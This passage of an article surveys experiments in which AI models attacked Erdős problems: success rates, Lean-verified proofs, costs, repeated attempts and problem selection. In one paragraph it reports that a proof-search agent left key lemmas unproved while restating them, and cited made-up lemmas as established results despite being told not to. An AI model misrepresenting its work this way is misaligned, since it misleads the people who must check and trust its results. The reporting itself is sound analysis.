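The 200 graded answers are more useful than the 700 problems to someone deciding whether to believe a proof they already have from a model. About one in 15 of those answers correctly solved the intended question, even though all 200 had passed an automated check. Feng and colleagues point out that people who argue that AI speeds up mathematics tend to present only the successes and leave out the hours spent checking wrong answers, fixing subtle errors and searching for earlier solutions. In their experiment, the final step of comparing correct answers with the literature and with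 Erdős's intentions took the longest.

### Computer-checked attempts

Asking for proofs in Lean removes most of the work of checking the mathematics. *Advancing Mathematics Research with AI-Driven Formal Proof Search* (Tsoukalas, Kovsharov and colleagues, May 2026) reports a test of this approach at Google DeepMind. An agent attempted all 353 Erdős statements then in Formal Conjectures, an open library of problems written in Lean. It proved nine, or 2.5%, at a cost of a few hundred dollars per problem.

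The agent ran many copies of Gemini 3.1 Pro, each of which wrote part of a proof, read Lean's error messages and tried again. A cheaper model ranked the unfinished proofs so that the copies could build on the promising ones. The copies could also use AlphaProof, a system trained to prove theorems in Lean, to fill in missing steps. The search ended after 3,000 rounds. Whenever the agent succeeded, experts checked that the Lean statement matched the original problem.

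One of the nine was #125. Let $A$ be the set of whole numbers whose base-3 digits are all 0 or 1 (0, 1, 3, 4, 9, …), and let $B$ be the corresponding set in base 4 (0, 1, 4, 5, 16, …). The question is whether the numbers of the form $a+b$, with $a$ in $A$ and $b$ in $B$, have positive lower density.

They might not, because the sums can leave gaps, such as one just below $3^5=243$ and $4^4=256$. The largest member of $A$ below 243 is 121, and the largest member of $B$ below 256 is 85, which add up to 206. Any sum that uses a larger member of either set is at least 243, so none of the 36 numbers from 207 to 242 is a sum. This gap exists because a power of 3 is close to a power of 4. The agent's proof combines such gaps at many scales to show that the lower density is 0.

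Adamczewski and Bloom note that the nine successes cover only seven Erdős problems, because the library lists parts and variants separately. They consider four of these problems (#26, #125, #152 and #846) unambiguously resolved. The agent settled two of the three parts of #12 and only a variant of #138.

Whether the seventh problem, #741, counts as solved depends on the meaning of "density". The first part asks whether, when the sums of two members of a set $A$ have positive density, $A$ can always be split into two pieces for which the same is true. The agent proved this for upper density and disproved it for density defined as an exact limit. The version with lower density is still open.

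Tsoukalas and colleagues also looked at a random sample of the failures. The agent often reduced a problem to one helper lemma that restated it in slightly different words, then left that lemma unproved. Telling it not to do this didn't help. In other cases it relied on made-up lemmas that it described as established results. A reader could miss either fault in an ordinary written proof, but Lean doesn't accept a proof with either fault as finished.

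A much simpler agent later solved the same nine statements, though it cost more on the hardest ones. The researchers ran it only on statements they already knew could be solved, so the result doesn't show how many of the 353 it would have solved.

### How much a second attempt helps

OpenAI ran a small experiment on repeated attempts in April 2026. Alexeev, Putterman and colleagues (2026) presented solutions to five Erdős problems by an internal OpenAI model in *Short proofs in combinatorics, probability and number theory II*. After checking each solution, they gave the same problem to the publicly available GPT-5.4 Pro five separate times.

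GPT-5.4 Pro solved #1141 in all five attempts. The problem asks whether there are infinitely many numbers $n$ for which $n-k^2$ is prime whenever $k$ has no common factor with $n$ and $k^2$ is less than $n$. For example, 60 is such a number because the only values of $k$ to check are 1 and 7, and 60 − 1 = 59 and 60 − 49 = 11 are both prime. There are only finitely many such numbers. The proof is a short deduction from a published theorem by Paul Pollack, which may be why the model found it so reliably.

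On #960, a question about lines through exactly two points of a set, GPT-5.4 Pro succeeded once in five attempts, with a slightly weaker result than the internal model's. It never solved #987, #990 or #1091. Overall, six of the 25 attempts succeeded, or 24%. This is far above 1–2%, but a stronger model had already solved all five problems, so they were not a fair sample of open problems.

Five attempts are also too few to tell a hard problem from an impossible one. A model with a 45% chance of success on each attempt would still fail all five about one time in 20. The failures on #987, #990 and #1091 show that GPT-5.4 Pro doesn't solve them reliably, but it might solve one on a sixth attempt.

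Adamczewski and Bloom's extra runs of GPT-6 Astra on their 68 hard conjectures provide more data on repeated attempts. The model solved five of the conjectures at least once, succeeding in 14 of its 20 attempts on those five, including all six on #74. It also tried another 56 conjectures two to five times each, and all 172 attempts failed.

The chance of success therefore varies widely between problems, even within a list that one mathematician chose for difficulty. Most of the conjectures seem well beyond the model, but it solves a few nearly every time. Repeated attempts help most with the problems in between, such as #548 and #571, each of which took three attempts to solve once. A user can learn little from an average success rate about which kind of problem they have.

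### The hardest problems

Bloom chose the 68 conjectures from the 652 problems open on his website in August 2026. He picked those that seemed most difficult and interesting, and he required that a human solution to any of them be worthy of a paper in a high-level journal. He estimated that AI had previously solved only three to five Erdős problems of this standard. By contrast, many of the 700 problems in Feng and colleagues' experiment were obscure.

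In the main test, each model had one attempt per conjecture, with a limit of $300 and 72 hours. It had no internet access but could search an offline collection of research papers, and it had to submit a complete Lean proof or disproof. GPT-6 Astra disproved #74 for $218 and proved #126 for $247, a score of 3%. The other four models, two from OpenAI and two versions of Anthropic's Claude Fable, scored 0%.

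Adamczewski and Bloom left one of GPT-6 Astra's results out of its score because it had gone over budget. OpenAI had not yet published the model's prices, so they used GPT-5.6 Sol's, which turned out to be about half as high. This gave Astra almost twice the intended budget, and the extra spending let it disprove #1, which Erdős had called "perhaps my first serious problem", at a true cost of $405.

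Problem #1 is about sets of positive whole numbers in which every selection of members has a different sum. The powers of 2 are one example, but {3, 5, 6, 7} also works and has a smaller largest member than {1, 2, 4, 8}. Erdős asked whether the largest member of such a set with $n$ members must always be at least some fixed fraction of $2^n$. GPT-6 Astra showed that it can be an arbitrarily small fraction of $2^n$. This result adds nothing to the official score, although it is the most notable in the test if judged by the age of the problem, which dates from 1931 and was probably the oldest open Erdős problem.

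With so few successes, the gap between 3% and 0% is weak evidence by itself. A model that solves 3% of such problems would score zero on a list of 68 about one time in eight. The repeated successes on #74 and #126 are better evidence that GPT-6 Astra could do something the other models couldn't, though they had only one attempt each.

The main test cost roughly $20,000, or about $10,000 for each of the two conjectures GPT-6 Astra solved. Including the extra attempts, Adamczewski and Bloom spent more than $220,000 to solve five, so the additional three cost roughly $67,000 each.

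By 29 October 2026, 17 of the 68 (25%) had solutions, according to the website for Adamczewski and Bloom's benchmark. That figure combines everyone's successes, regardless of how much they spent or how many times they tried, so it is not a success rate for any model.

Many of the 17 came from a single OpenAI release on 6 October, *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*, which presented new results by an unreleased model across a broad range of mathematics. This time the number of problems attempted was reported. According to Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026), in *On mass-produced math*, OpenAI gave the model about 4,000 open problems and released results on 372 of them, or 9%. About 63% of the 372 results were full solutions, or 6% of the problems attempted, and another 27% covered special cases. Complete Lean proofs accompanied 42% of the 372, or about 4% of the problems attempted.

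Leech and colleagues estimate very roughly that each result cost $100 to $1,000 in computing. That is similar to the budget in Adamczewski and Bloom's test, with a stronger model and a much broader list of problems. They also note that the 9% is well below the 45% in an earlier OpenAI announcement. The gap more likely comes from different lists of problems than from OpenAI's models becoming worse at mathematics.

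### Why the rates do not form a trend

The four studies of Erdős problems differ in almost every respect that could affect their results:

| Study | How the problems were selected | How answers were checked | Successes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feng and colleagues | Bloom's site listed them as open | People read those that passed an AI check | 13 of 700 problems (1.9%) |
| Alexeev and colleagues | A stronger model had solved them | People read the proofs | 6 of 25 attempts (24%) |
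| Tsoukalas and colleagues | Someone had written them in Lean | Lean, with experts checking the statements | 9 of 353 statements (2.5%) |
| Adamczewski and Bloom | Bloom judged them hard and interesting | Lean | 2 of 68 conjectures (3%) |

Excluding the retries by Alexeev and colleagues, the success rate rose from 1.9% in December 2025 to 2.5% in May 2026 and 3% in September. This small rise understates how much AI improved over those nine months, because the last list of problems was much harder than the first. If the models had stayed the same, the rate would probably have fallen to about zero, as it did for four of the five models in September.

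A system's success rate depends on which problems it is given. Tsoukalas and colleagues also ran their agent on 492 conjectures from the encyclopedia of number sequences. It proved 44 of them, or 9%, more than three times its rate on the Erdős statements.

In *OEIS Open*, Adamczewski later tested a much simpler agent with newer models on the same 492 conjectures. It solved 147 with a budget of $50 per conjecture. He estimated from a random subset that the best models would solve about 216, or 44%, at $200 each. The newest models were only a few percentage points ahead of the previous generation, so a larger budget made more difference on this list than a newer model. But on Bloom's 68 conjectures, only the newest model solved anything.

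The amount of human help is harder to quantify. Adamczewski and Bloom allowed none, and Somani gave none after his first message about #281. Alexeev and colleagues asked GPT-5.4 Pro a follow-up question about #1141, but only after it had solved the original problem and they had noticed that its solution should generalise. Tao's wiki covers a much wider range of activity. *From Solvers to Research* counts 77 problems there for which people had used AI to search the literature, and finds that literature search, formalisation and collaboration between people and AI each account for more problems than AI working alone. A count of problems on which AI "helped" will therefore be much larger than a count of those it solved.

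The way answers are checked also affects which successes count. A model may find a correct argument but fail to write it in Lean, for example because the argument relies on a standard theorem that nobody has added to Mathlib. Adamczewski and Bloom think their scores may substantially understate the models' mathematical ability for this reason. Technical faults can have the same effect. *h1* (2026) tested another proof-writing system on some of the statements that Tsoukalas and colleagues' agent had solved. All 16 of the system's attempts at #125 counted as failures because Lean timed out.

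When success is graded by Lean alone, a proof doesn't have to be new to count. The proof of #281 would still have counted after KoishiChan's discovery, but a tally limited to new results would have excluded it.

The list of open problems also keeps changing. Willems compared an early snapshot of Bloom's database with one from 17 October 2026 and found that 224 more problems were resolved. The number of unresolved problems still rose slightly, from 640 to 645, because Bloom had added 229 problems. Tao's 1–2% figure applied to the list as it stood in January. People and models have since solved many of the easier problems on that list, so a model that solved 2% of the remaining problems would be better than one that solved 2% in January.

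Even a fixed list of conjectures becomes less useful over time, because later models may have learned the published solutions. Adamczewski and Bloom therefore suggest removing solved conjectures and comparing all the models on the rest. Removing the 17 solved by late October leaves 51. GPT-6 Astra solved two conjectures in the original test, both among those 17, so its score on the remaining 51 is zero.
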